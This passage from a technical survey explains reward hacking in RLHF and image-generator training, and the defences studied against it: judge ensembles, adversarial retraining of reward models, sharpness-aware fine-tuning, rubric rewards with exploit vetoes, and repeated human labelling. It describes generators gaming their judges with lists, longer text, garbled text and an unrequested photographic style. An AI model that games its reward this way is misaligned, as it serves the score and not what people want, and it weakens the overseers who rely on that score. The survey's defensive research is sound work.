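3. During training, generate new images and match those that fall short of the frontier with points on it.
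4. Pass gradients back through the judges to move each image's scores toward its match.

The third step uses optimal transport, a method for pairing the members of two groups, here by making the total squared distance between their scores as small as possible. Suppose the frontier has two images, with scores of (0.9, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8) for agreement with the prompt and attractiveness. Two new images score (0.5, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3). Matching the first new image with the first frontier image and the second with the second gives a total of $0.25+0.41=0.66$, while the opposite pairing gives 1.00. Training therefore moves the first new image mainly toward agreement with the prompt and the second toward a balance of agreement and attractiveness.

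For weak judges, the frontier comes from images generated before training, so the targets can't drift as the generator changes. GPT-4o checks the outputs for early signs of collapse, using a summary of the image failures previously seen with each judge. When it detects a problem, the system drops the weak judge responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. The remaining strong judges can then set new targets from images generated during training.

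Average scores can hide reward hacking, because a large gain with one judge can outweigh losses with the others. Ba and colleagues therefore also measure the share of images that every judge scores above the original generator's. That share was 48.0% with two judges, which they describe as an 11% improvement over strong baselines, but only 17.1% with four. Human raters preferred the method's images nearly 80% of the time, which is better evidence than any of the automatic scores. But these results are for the whole system, including the GPT-4o monitor and the returns to earlier checkpoints, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from giving each prompt its own target.

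## Making a learned judge harder to exploit

A KL penalty or early stopping limits how far a generator can exploit a judge but doesn't correct the judge's errors. Developers can also improve the judge by combining several reward models, training one on its own mistakes, smoothing its scores or adding checks for things it overlooks. All of these defences have raised measured quality, but a generator can still exploit weaknesses in each of them.

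### Three ways to combine scores

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same output. If their errors differ, an answer that fools one of them will usually score lower with the others. Suppose three reward models score two answers:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.0 | 1.19 |
| B | 0.5, 0.7, 3.0 | 1.40 | 0.5 | 0.76 |

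The mean favours B because of a single very high score, which may well be an error. The worst-case score is the lowest of the three. The variance-penalised score starts from the mean $\bar r$ and subtracts a charge for disagreement:

$$\bar r-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

This example uses $k=3$ reward models and $\lambda=0.5$. B's scores have a variance of 1.29, so B loses 0.64. Both cautious scores favour A, which would be a mistake if B were excellent and only the third reward model scored it accurately.

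In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested all three scores with a design based on Gao and colleagues' simulated rater. They trained five small reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

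In best-of-n with up to 12,500 outputs, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single reward model, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. The two cautious scores showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did with noisy labels.

PPO was harder to control. The cautious scores reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty, which didn't noticeably lower quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which did lower quality. With noisy labels, the variance between the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the generator trained on their mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that training on the mean lets a generator exploit individual reward models.

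In most cases, four reward models worked about as well as an ensemble of five. The extra computation is moderate because the developer fine-tunes several copies of one pretrained model, though every output then needs several scores.

### Errors that all the reward models share

Starting from one pretrained model is also a weakness. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two that came from different pretrained models picked different winners from 16 outputs more than half the time.

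Ensembles of five reward models worked better when their members came from different pretrained models. For summaries chosen by best-of-n, the average single reward model gave a win rate of 85.3% against the original generator. An ensemble whose members shared a pretrained model reached 87.3%, and one whose members came from five different pretrained models reached 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons judged these results, so it may share some of the ensembles' errors. When the researchers used PaLM 2 as the judge, ensembles still did better than single reward models, but more of the reinforcement learning runs showed overoptimisation.

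Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the generator's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. Training for factual accuracy instead produced short summaries with fewer numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so a cautious score that penalises disagreement could not discourage them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves outputs far from the original comparisons, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

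Using the worst-case score also requires the ensemble's members to score on a common scale. Because the Bradley–Terry loss fixes only the differences between scores for a prompt, one member might score every answer 5 points lower than the others. Its score would then nearly always be the minimum, and the ensemble would act like a single reward model. The researchers prevented this with a small penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each training pair close to zero.

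In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, an Apple study, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that if reward models' errors are unbiased, training on a large enough ensemble of them approaches the result of training on the gold reward. If the reward models share errors, reward hacking persists.

In the earlier example of an overrated answer, the generator's answers were 89% ordinary (quality 0), 10% good (quality 1) and 1% bad (quality −1), and the reward model scored them 0, 1 and 2. The optimal generator under a KL penalty weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.5$, average quality after training is 0.09, the same as before training. If two more reward models correctly score the bad answers −1, the bad answers' mean score across the three models falls from 2 to 0, and average quality rises to 0.44. If the new models make the same error as the first,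 average quality stays at 0.09.

A weaker penalty makes the judge's errors much more harmful. If the judge overrates bad answers by 3 points, their frequency relative to other answers becomes $e^{6}$, or about 400, times what it should be. Halving the penalty's weight, $\beta$, raises that factor to about 160,000.

This calculation uses only the original generator's outputs, so a developer with gold scores for a sample of them could compare ensembles before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a general formula for this comparison. However, a sample can easily miss rare errors: in this example, 50 sampled answers would include no bad ones about 60% of the time.

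### Training on misjudged answers

Developers can also search for a reward model's errors and train it on them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduced REFORM, a method that uses the reward model itself to guide the search.

The search needs answers whose quality is known even though the reward model misjudges them. To find good answers with low scores, REFORM works like this:

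1. Start with a generator that already gives the kind of answer people preferred.
2. At each point in the answer, take its five most likely next tokens.
3. Add each one to the partial answer, score the results and choose the token with the lowest score, with an allowance for fluency.
4. Keep the finished answer if it scores below the answer that people rejected for the same prompt.

The third step chooses the token that minimises $r-\alpha\log\pi$, where $\pi$ is the generator's probability for the token and the constant $\alpha$ sets how much fluency counts. The paper prints a plus sign instead of the minus, which would favour unlikely tokens. To find bad answers with high scores, the method uses a generator trained on reversed preferences and chooses tokens that raise the score.

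Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently. They added the misjudged answers to the data with the correct ranking and trained a new reward model from scratch. On one dataset this increased the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790, or two new pairs for every one selected. The fourth step therefore seems to have removed nothing, although the researchers report that the search sometimes failed. Fine-tuning the old reward model on the new pairs alone lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 51.5%, close to chance.

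They tested the new reward models on two datasets about harmful requests. A language model altered the preferred answers by making them wordier, capitalising or misspelling harmful words, or repeating harmful phrases. On average, these changes reduced the new reward models' accuracy less than the old ones', except for capitalisation, where the new models' results were slightly worse. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could be due to chance.

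Generators trained with the new reward model gave slightly less harmful answers, according to Google's Gemini, and their text was about as readable. But the PPO runs used early stopping, so the experiments don't show how the reward model would perform under long optimisation.

The new training data may also create a weakness. Some of the "good" answers that REFORM finds are harmless but full of misspellings and random capitals. A reward model that learns to rank these above well-written harmful answers may penalise bad writing less. The researchers argue that the generator won't produce such text because the KL penalty keeps it close to its original style. They also say the search can't cover every failure, and that people could check the new pairs to improve their quality.

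### Why reward gradients can mislead

Image judges can make errors that gradient training easily finds. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that people can hardly see but that greatly alters a neural network's output, because many tiny effects add up.

Suppose a 512-by-512 image has pixel values from 0 to 1, and each of the 786,432 entries in its reward gradient is 0.002 or −0.002. Changing each value by 0.001 in the direction that raises the score adds about $786{,}432\times0.001\times0.002=1.6$ to the score. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.002. Reward backpropagation trains the generator to change its images in the direction that raises the score, so some of the increase may be unrelated to visible quality.

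Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, a study from March, measure this risk by how far a judge's score can fall when an image changes slightly. They call this sharpness:

$$S=r(x)-\min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert<\rho}r(x+\epsilon).$$

They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2 as the judge and tracked sharpness during the run. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so the images tended to score worse with these two judges when sharpness was high. This fits their explanation, but two quantities that both drift during one training run can be strongly correlated without one causing the other.

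Their remedy is to maximise the lowest score in an image's neighbourhood. Suppose one image scores 0.9 but drops to 0.3 after a tiny change, while another scores 0.7 and drops only to 0.65. Ordinary training prefers the first image and the new method prefers the second. Each update has four steps:

1. Generate an image and compute the reward gradient for its pixels and for the generator's weights.
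2. Shift the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and generate the image again from the same noise.
3. Change the new image's pixels slightly in the direction that lowered the first image's score.
4. Compute the gradient of the resulting score and use it to update the original weights.

The judge does not need retraining, because the method changes only the image and the generator's weights. But each update needs a second pass through the sampler, which should roughly double the computation.

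The table shows scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 before and after adding the method to four kinds of gradient training. HPSv2.1 was the judge used in training, and its scores are multiplied by 100.

| Training method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 |
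| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 |

AlignProp's large gain was measured against a weak baseline. Ordinary AlignProp training had barely improved on the original generator's HPSv2.1 score and had lowered its PickScore. Gains were much smaller for the two strongest methods and on newer generators. On FLUX.1-dev, for example, adding the method to ReFL raised PickScore from 22.57 to 22.64. Drift from the original images, measured by FID, fell from 76 to 49 for ReFL but rose slightly for DRTune, from 89 to 93.

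Most of this evidence comes from other learned judges. Kim and Sim also ran a study with 17 people, but they describe it as too small for firm conclusions. Smoothing is unlikely to correct broad errors. If a judge gives higher scores to stronger colours across a wide range of images, a tiny change to one image will hardly affect its score, and the method will treat the judge's preference as reliable.

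### Arena's recipe

An October 2026 paper from Arena, a website where people vote between the outputs of unnamed models, combines several defences. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* starts with a reward model built on the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers trained it on roughly 5 million votes comparing images from more than 100 generators. They made small random changes to the images' colour and brightness and added noise, so that the reward model would depend less on such details.

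This reward model wasn't safe to use alone. When the researchers trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, only on the reward model's scores, the reward kept rising while quality levelled off and then fell. Gemini 3.5 Flash, acting as an LLM judge, never preferred the trained generator to the original more than 51% of the time. The images remained attractive, but they left out more and more of what the prompts described.

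The full recipe adds two kinds of rubric. For each of 10,000 training prompts, one version of Gemini wrote an average of 18 yes/no questions about what the image should contain. Some questions depend on others, so if the image has no dog, the question about the colour of its collar is automatically scored "no". The second rubric checks for unwanted additions, such as scenery behind an object when the prompt asks for a plain background. It applies only to the 31% of prompts that Gemini classed as strict, because extra details are often welcome when a prompt is open-ended. Qwen3.6-27B answers the questions during training, and each rubric's score is the share of "yes" answers.

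Before adding the rewards together, the researchers normalise each one by its mean and standard deviation so that all have equal weight. GRPO normalises its scores in the same way, but the researchers use the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch. Without normalisation, the reward with the widest spread would dominate. If preference scores had a standard deviation of 2 and rubric scores one of 0.1, a typical difference in preference score would count 20 times as much as a typical difference in rubric score.

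The researchers then looked at 205 cases where the trained generator had done badly and found two recurring exploits. The generator added unrequested garbled text, and it made images look like photographs when the prompt specified another style. They wrote a detector for each. The text detector queries Qwen about a single image. The style detector compares the image with one that the original generator made for the same prompt, in both orders, and runs only when a photographic look would be wrong.

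### Vetoes that never add reward

A detector can cancel a positive preference reward but can't add anything. If $z$ is the normalised preference reward and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, the reward becomes

$$\bar z=z-v\max(z,0).$$

Suppose two images both contain garbled text. The first has a preference reward of 1.5, so its new reward is $1.5-1.5=0$. The second has a reward of −0.5, which doesn't change because $\max(-0.5,0)=0$. A clean image with a reward of 0.3 keeps that reward and now ranks above both.

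Giving every image a bonus for passing the detectors would be simpler, but the generator could then earn reward by satisfying the detectors instead of making better images. In a direct comparison, the trained generator beat the original 63% of the time with vetoes and 53% with bonuses. With PickScore as the preference reward, the figures were 57% and 42%.

The veto is fairly mild because zero is the average preference reward in a batch, so an image with garbled text still gets average credit for preference. If the image follows the prompt unusually well, its total reward can be above average and training may reinforce it.

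The table shows how often two LLM judges preferred each version of FLUX.2-dev to the original on 1,000 prompts.

| Rewards used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Required content only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference and required content | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| The same, plus unwanted additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, plus detectors | 63.5% | 56.7% |
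| Average of the last two generators' weights | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Most of the improvement came from combining preference with the rubrics. The detectors made no clear difference to the overall win rate, given margins of error of about 2.5 percentage points. But they changed which images won, with more wins for accurate content and clean text. The two generators lost on mostly different prompts, which may be why averaging their weights helped. For each row, the researchers chose the best of five checkpoints using these same prompts, so all the figures are probably a little high. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, the averaged generator won 60% of the time.

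The detectors catch only exploits that someone has already noticed. The researchers trained a generator, studied its failures, wrote the detectors and then trained again. During the second run, the generator could have found other exploits, as happened when Lyu and colleagues blocked a flaw. Catching a new exploit would take another round of inspection, and inspectors might miss it if the images still looked good.

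The strongest evidence for the recipe comes from blind votes by Arena's users. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1133 (±14) to 1202 (±13), which means people would choose the new version over the original about 60% of the time. The version without detectors or weight averaging had already reached 1190. Votes from the same population trained the reward model, so people elsewhere might like the changes less.

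The researchers also applied the recipe to Ideogram-4, which was already the highest-rated open generator on the site. Its rating rose from 1204 (±4) to 1224 (±13), equivalent to winning about 53% of the time against the original. The two ranges nearly overlap, and the researchers trained with a single random seed. They used no detectors in this run because they had seen no clear reward hacking, but they had to add a reward for correctly written text because training without one had damaged Ideogram-4's ability to put readable words in its images.

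## How many human ratings are still needed

Reward models usually learn from comparisons of the original generator's outputs. Fine-tuning then changes the generator, until the judge is scoring outputs unlike any its raters saw. A judge trained only once therefore goes stale, and the usual remedy is to repeat the whole process:

1. Sample pairs of outputs from the current generator.
2. Have people compare them.
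3. Retrain the reward model on the new comparisons, usually together with the old ones.
4. Fine-tune the generator on the new scores, then return to the first step.

Anthropic has used this cycle for Claude and Meta for Llama, according to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025).

### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much the cycle helps. They used instructions from the AlpacaFarm simulator, a generator with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. Each of the four rounds added comparisons for 1,000 instructions, followed by 6,000 steps of PPO. They varied three things:

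- **Data.** The reward model learned from the latest round's comparisons, from all rounds' comparisons, or from a sample of all rounds that kept the total constant.
- **Reward model.** The generator trained on the newest reward model, on the mean or minimum score from all the rounds' models, or on one model with their averaged weights.
- **Starting point.** Each round started from the original generator, from the previous round's generator, or from a blend of earlier weights.

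In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and fell below zero on the study's scale. By the fourth round, generators restarted from the original one kept a positive gold reward at the same KL divergence, however the researchers combined the data. Using only the latest comparisons avoided the collapse with no more data than in the first round, so fresh comparisons help even without a larger dataset. Using all the comparisons worked best, but by the fourth round this took four times as many comparisons.

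Combining reward models gave little benefit over using only the newest one, except with the larger reward models. The generator's starting point in each round mattered more. Restarting from the original generator was the most reliable choice. A generator that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

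Gains flattened after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. As the judge's scores approached the gold scores, there were fewer errors left to correct. Each round also added proportionally less data, with the second doubling the number of comparisons and the fourth increasing it by only a third, and the benefit grows very slowly as comparisons are added. Restarting also discards the previous generator's improvements, which limits the gains from later rounds.

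In these experiments, a reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied every comparison in place of human raters, so the results can't reveal exploits that would fool that model too. Human raters are also less consistent, so correcting the same errors with their ratings might take more comparisons or more rounds.

### When retraining reinforces errors

Retraining the judge can also fail. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that a generator can influence its future judge, because its outputs become the judge's training data. If the judge is too small to represent people's preferences, correcting its error on one kind of output may create an error on another, which the generator then exploits.

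In one simulation, the generator first moved toward the best possible output and then drifted away from it, even though the judge received correct scores for the generator's recent outputs throughout. The drift was most likely when the judge was too small, and a larger judge often helped.

Their remedy measures how much an output's score changes when the judge is retrained. If the score falls from 2.0 to 1.6, the judge had probably been overrating that output, so the method subtracts a further penalty proportional to the drop. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama generator, the corrected version beat ordinary repeated training on 242 prompts, lost on 201 and tied on 374. The gain was small, and language models supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts.

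*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proposes updating the judge on the generator's current outputs without new labels. This could make its scores more consistent on those outputs, but it adds no information about what people think of them.

### Rating the most uncertain pairs

Many comparisons teach a judge almost nothing. If a prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, a rater's time is better spent choosing between "positive" and "Neutral" than between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

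In the Google DeepMind study *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) select such pairs automatically. The generator writes 16 responses to a prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. A reward model with 100 small prediction networks estimates which response in each pair people would choose, and the rater sees the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most. If every network predicts a 50% chance for each response, the variance is zero. If half of them predict 90% for one response and half predict 10%, the variance is high, and one human choice would show which half is closer to the truth.

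The method also updates the judge and the generator after every 64 comparisons. Earlier methods of this kind eventually collapsed, and the researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their 9-billion-parameter generator matched one trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance. By their account, earlier work reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five.

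They also project that a million labels would match the results of a billion under the standard method, a 1,000-fold saving. The projection extends the standard method's curve from 200,000 labels to a billion, so it's far less certain than the measured tenfold saving. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated all the raters. It produces labels instantly, whereas people would have to finish about 310 successive batches to supply 20,000 labels.

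### Rating pairs with a clear difference

Uncertainty isn't always the best basis for choosing which answers to label. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer about 60,000 prompts, then compared ways to choose two answers per prompt for labelling. They used each resulting dataset to train a generator with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows gains over the starting model, measured by the average score on four tests for the generator and by RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

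| How the pair was chosen | Generator | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large Qwen model's answer over a small one's, with no label | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for generators and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs was worse than random for the generator and no better than random for the reward model. A generator trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with a large difference outperformed one trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 such pairs to match training on the full dataset.

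*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues the opposite, that near-ties are the most informative pairs to label. Either choice could be right, depending on the purpose. A reliable label on a near-tie helps a reward model score both answers precisely, whereas DPO pushes a generator toward one answer and away from the other, which achieves little if both are good. Human raters also disagree most on near-ties.

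The *ActiveUltraFeedback* experiments used labels from an LLM judge. Tests with human labels have been less encouraging. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which used crowdworkers' choices in robot-control tasks, no method did better with active selection than with random selection.

### Sending the hard cases to people

Disagreement between AI judges can determine how many people should rate a pair. For *CropReward* (2026), a photo-cropping dataset, five AI models voted on each of 106,995 pairs. Two people then rated a pair if the vote was unanimous, four if it was nearly unanimous, and six if it was more divided. People supplied all the final labels without seeing the votes, so they could still overrule a unanimous mistake. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that people agree more with one another when AI ratings clearly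 separate two responses, which supports this approach.

Other systems let AI label the easy cases alone. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends cases where a reward model is uncertain to a stronger LLM judge, and a developer could send them to people instead. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) trains a router that assigns e-commerce cases to a quick AI answer, an AI answer with reasoning or a human reviewer. The router needs a labelled training set, and the study didn't test how small that set could be.

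Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for the AI's probable mistakes:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs. If it still disagrees with a label after training on it, the label is probably wrong.
3. The method reverses the labels with the strongest disagreement automatically, and people check the next most doubtful ones.
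4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each counted four times, and on the AI labels that seem most reliable. The process then repeats.

When people labelled 6% of the pairs in a dataset of chatbot conversations, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. Labelling 7% of the pairs for summaries raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. However, the researchers produced the correct answers for this test by training a reward model on the original human labels and reversing the 20% to 25% with which it disagreed. Another reward model can probably predict these labels more easily than the original ones, so the real saving in human labelling may be smaller.

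| Work | Labels needed | Compared with | Who supplied them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Under 20,000 | 200,000 | A reward model |
| Melikidze and colleagues, generator | 5,000–10,000 | 60,000 | An LLM judge |
| Melikidze and colleagues, reward model | 40,000 | 60,000 | An LLM judge |
| Xu and colleagues | 6–7% of pairs | All pairs | People, partly corrected by a reward model |

Outside preference data, *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) assigns about 74% of lyrics to language models for annotation and estimates a 70% saving in human labour costs. A 2026 statistical review, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes methods that choose both the pair to compare and the person who rates it, because some raters are more reliable than others.

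### Correcting the judge's average

Developers also need to measure how good the current generator is. Prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023, combines many judge scores with a few human ratings. The judge scores a large set of outputs, people rate a small random sample, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on that sample:

$$\text{estimated quality}=\bar J_{\text{all}}-\bigl(\bar J_{\text{sample}}-\bar H_{\text{sample}}\bigr).$$

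Here $\bar J$ is the judge's average and $\bar H$ is the human average. Suppose the judge gives 10,000 outputs an average of 0.80. On a sample of 200, the judge's average is 0.78 and the human average is 0.70. The judge's scores are therefore too high by 0.08 on average, and the corrected estimate is $0.80-0.08=0.72$. This is 0.02 above the human average because the judge rated the full set 0.02 higher than the sample, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse.

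*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for yes/no verdicts. Its variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{e-b^2}{m},$$

where $p$ is the share of the $n$ outputs that the judge accepts, $m$ is the number of human ratings, $e$ is how often the judge and people disagree, and $b$ is the judge's average error. If they disagree on 16% of outputs in the example, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the 200 human ratings alone. The 10,000 judge scores are then worth only about 70 extra human ratings. If they disagree on 10%, the scores are worth over 200. If they disagree on 30%, the correction adds more noise than it removes. A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the judge's scores count, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

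The human ratings must be of outputs from the current generator, because the judge's average error changes during training. Suppose the generator learns to produce outputs that raise the judge's average score to 0.90 while people's average score falls to 0.60. Subtracting the old error of 0.08 would put people's average at 0.82, but a new sample would show that the error is now 0.30.

The sample of outputs that people rate also has to be random. If they rate only the outputs the judge is uncertain about, its error on those won't match its error overall. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* notes that most versions of the correction assume the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier answers, although some newer ones allow for it. The simplest solution is to keep two sets of human ratings, a targeted one for training the judge and a random one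 for measuring the generator. The correction applies only to the average score, so a generator trained on individual scores can still exploit the judge's errors.

### Can developers do without people?

The case for relying almost entirely on AI feedback is based on results as well as price. Lee and colleagues found that people liked summaries equally well whether the generator had trained on AI or human labels. In the *ActiveUltraFeedback* experiments, the best generator was trained without any labels, because the researchers assumed that the larger Qwen model's answer was better. Developers used this approach to train the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3.

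*Skywork-Reward-V2* trained reward models on 26 million preference pairs, of which people labelled less than 4%. People labelled data only in the first of two stages, which collected about a million pairs, and language models labelled some of those. In the second stage, reward models and LLM judges filtered the remaining data, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. When it came out in 2025, the 8-billion-parameter version beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks.

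The same project also provides some of the best evidence for keeping people involved. In a test of its first round, filtering new data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. A separate test compared three ways of working:

| What the human labellers had | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 |
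| The same, plus AI-written notes on what to look for | 1.1 |
| The same, plus search engines, AI assistants and a strict procedure | 3.2 |

The first gain is within the 0.6-point variation between the datasets the labellers worked on, so people who only read two responses and chose one may not have helped at all. The useful human labels came from people who checked facts and ran code with AI assistance.

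Other experiments also found limits to AI feedback. When Xu and colleagues removed the human labels from their method, accuracy stayed near 75% through five rounds. A reward model trained on the label-free Qwen pairs performed poorly, and the pairs' advantage for training generators shrank sharply when either of two alternatives replaced DPO. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which had more than 50 annotators and eight experts compare answers about images and video, argues that people handle ambiguous questions and close comparisons better than AI does. Most of this evidence involves AI judges from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap between human and AI feedback may be smaller with current models.

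Better judges wouldn't remove the need to find out what people want. Arena's image reward model was trained on about 5 million human votes, and people's tastes can change after a judge is trained. People can also notice failures that no judge was trained to detect, as researchers at Meta did when they read the refusals that their gold judge had given top scores.
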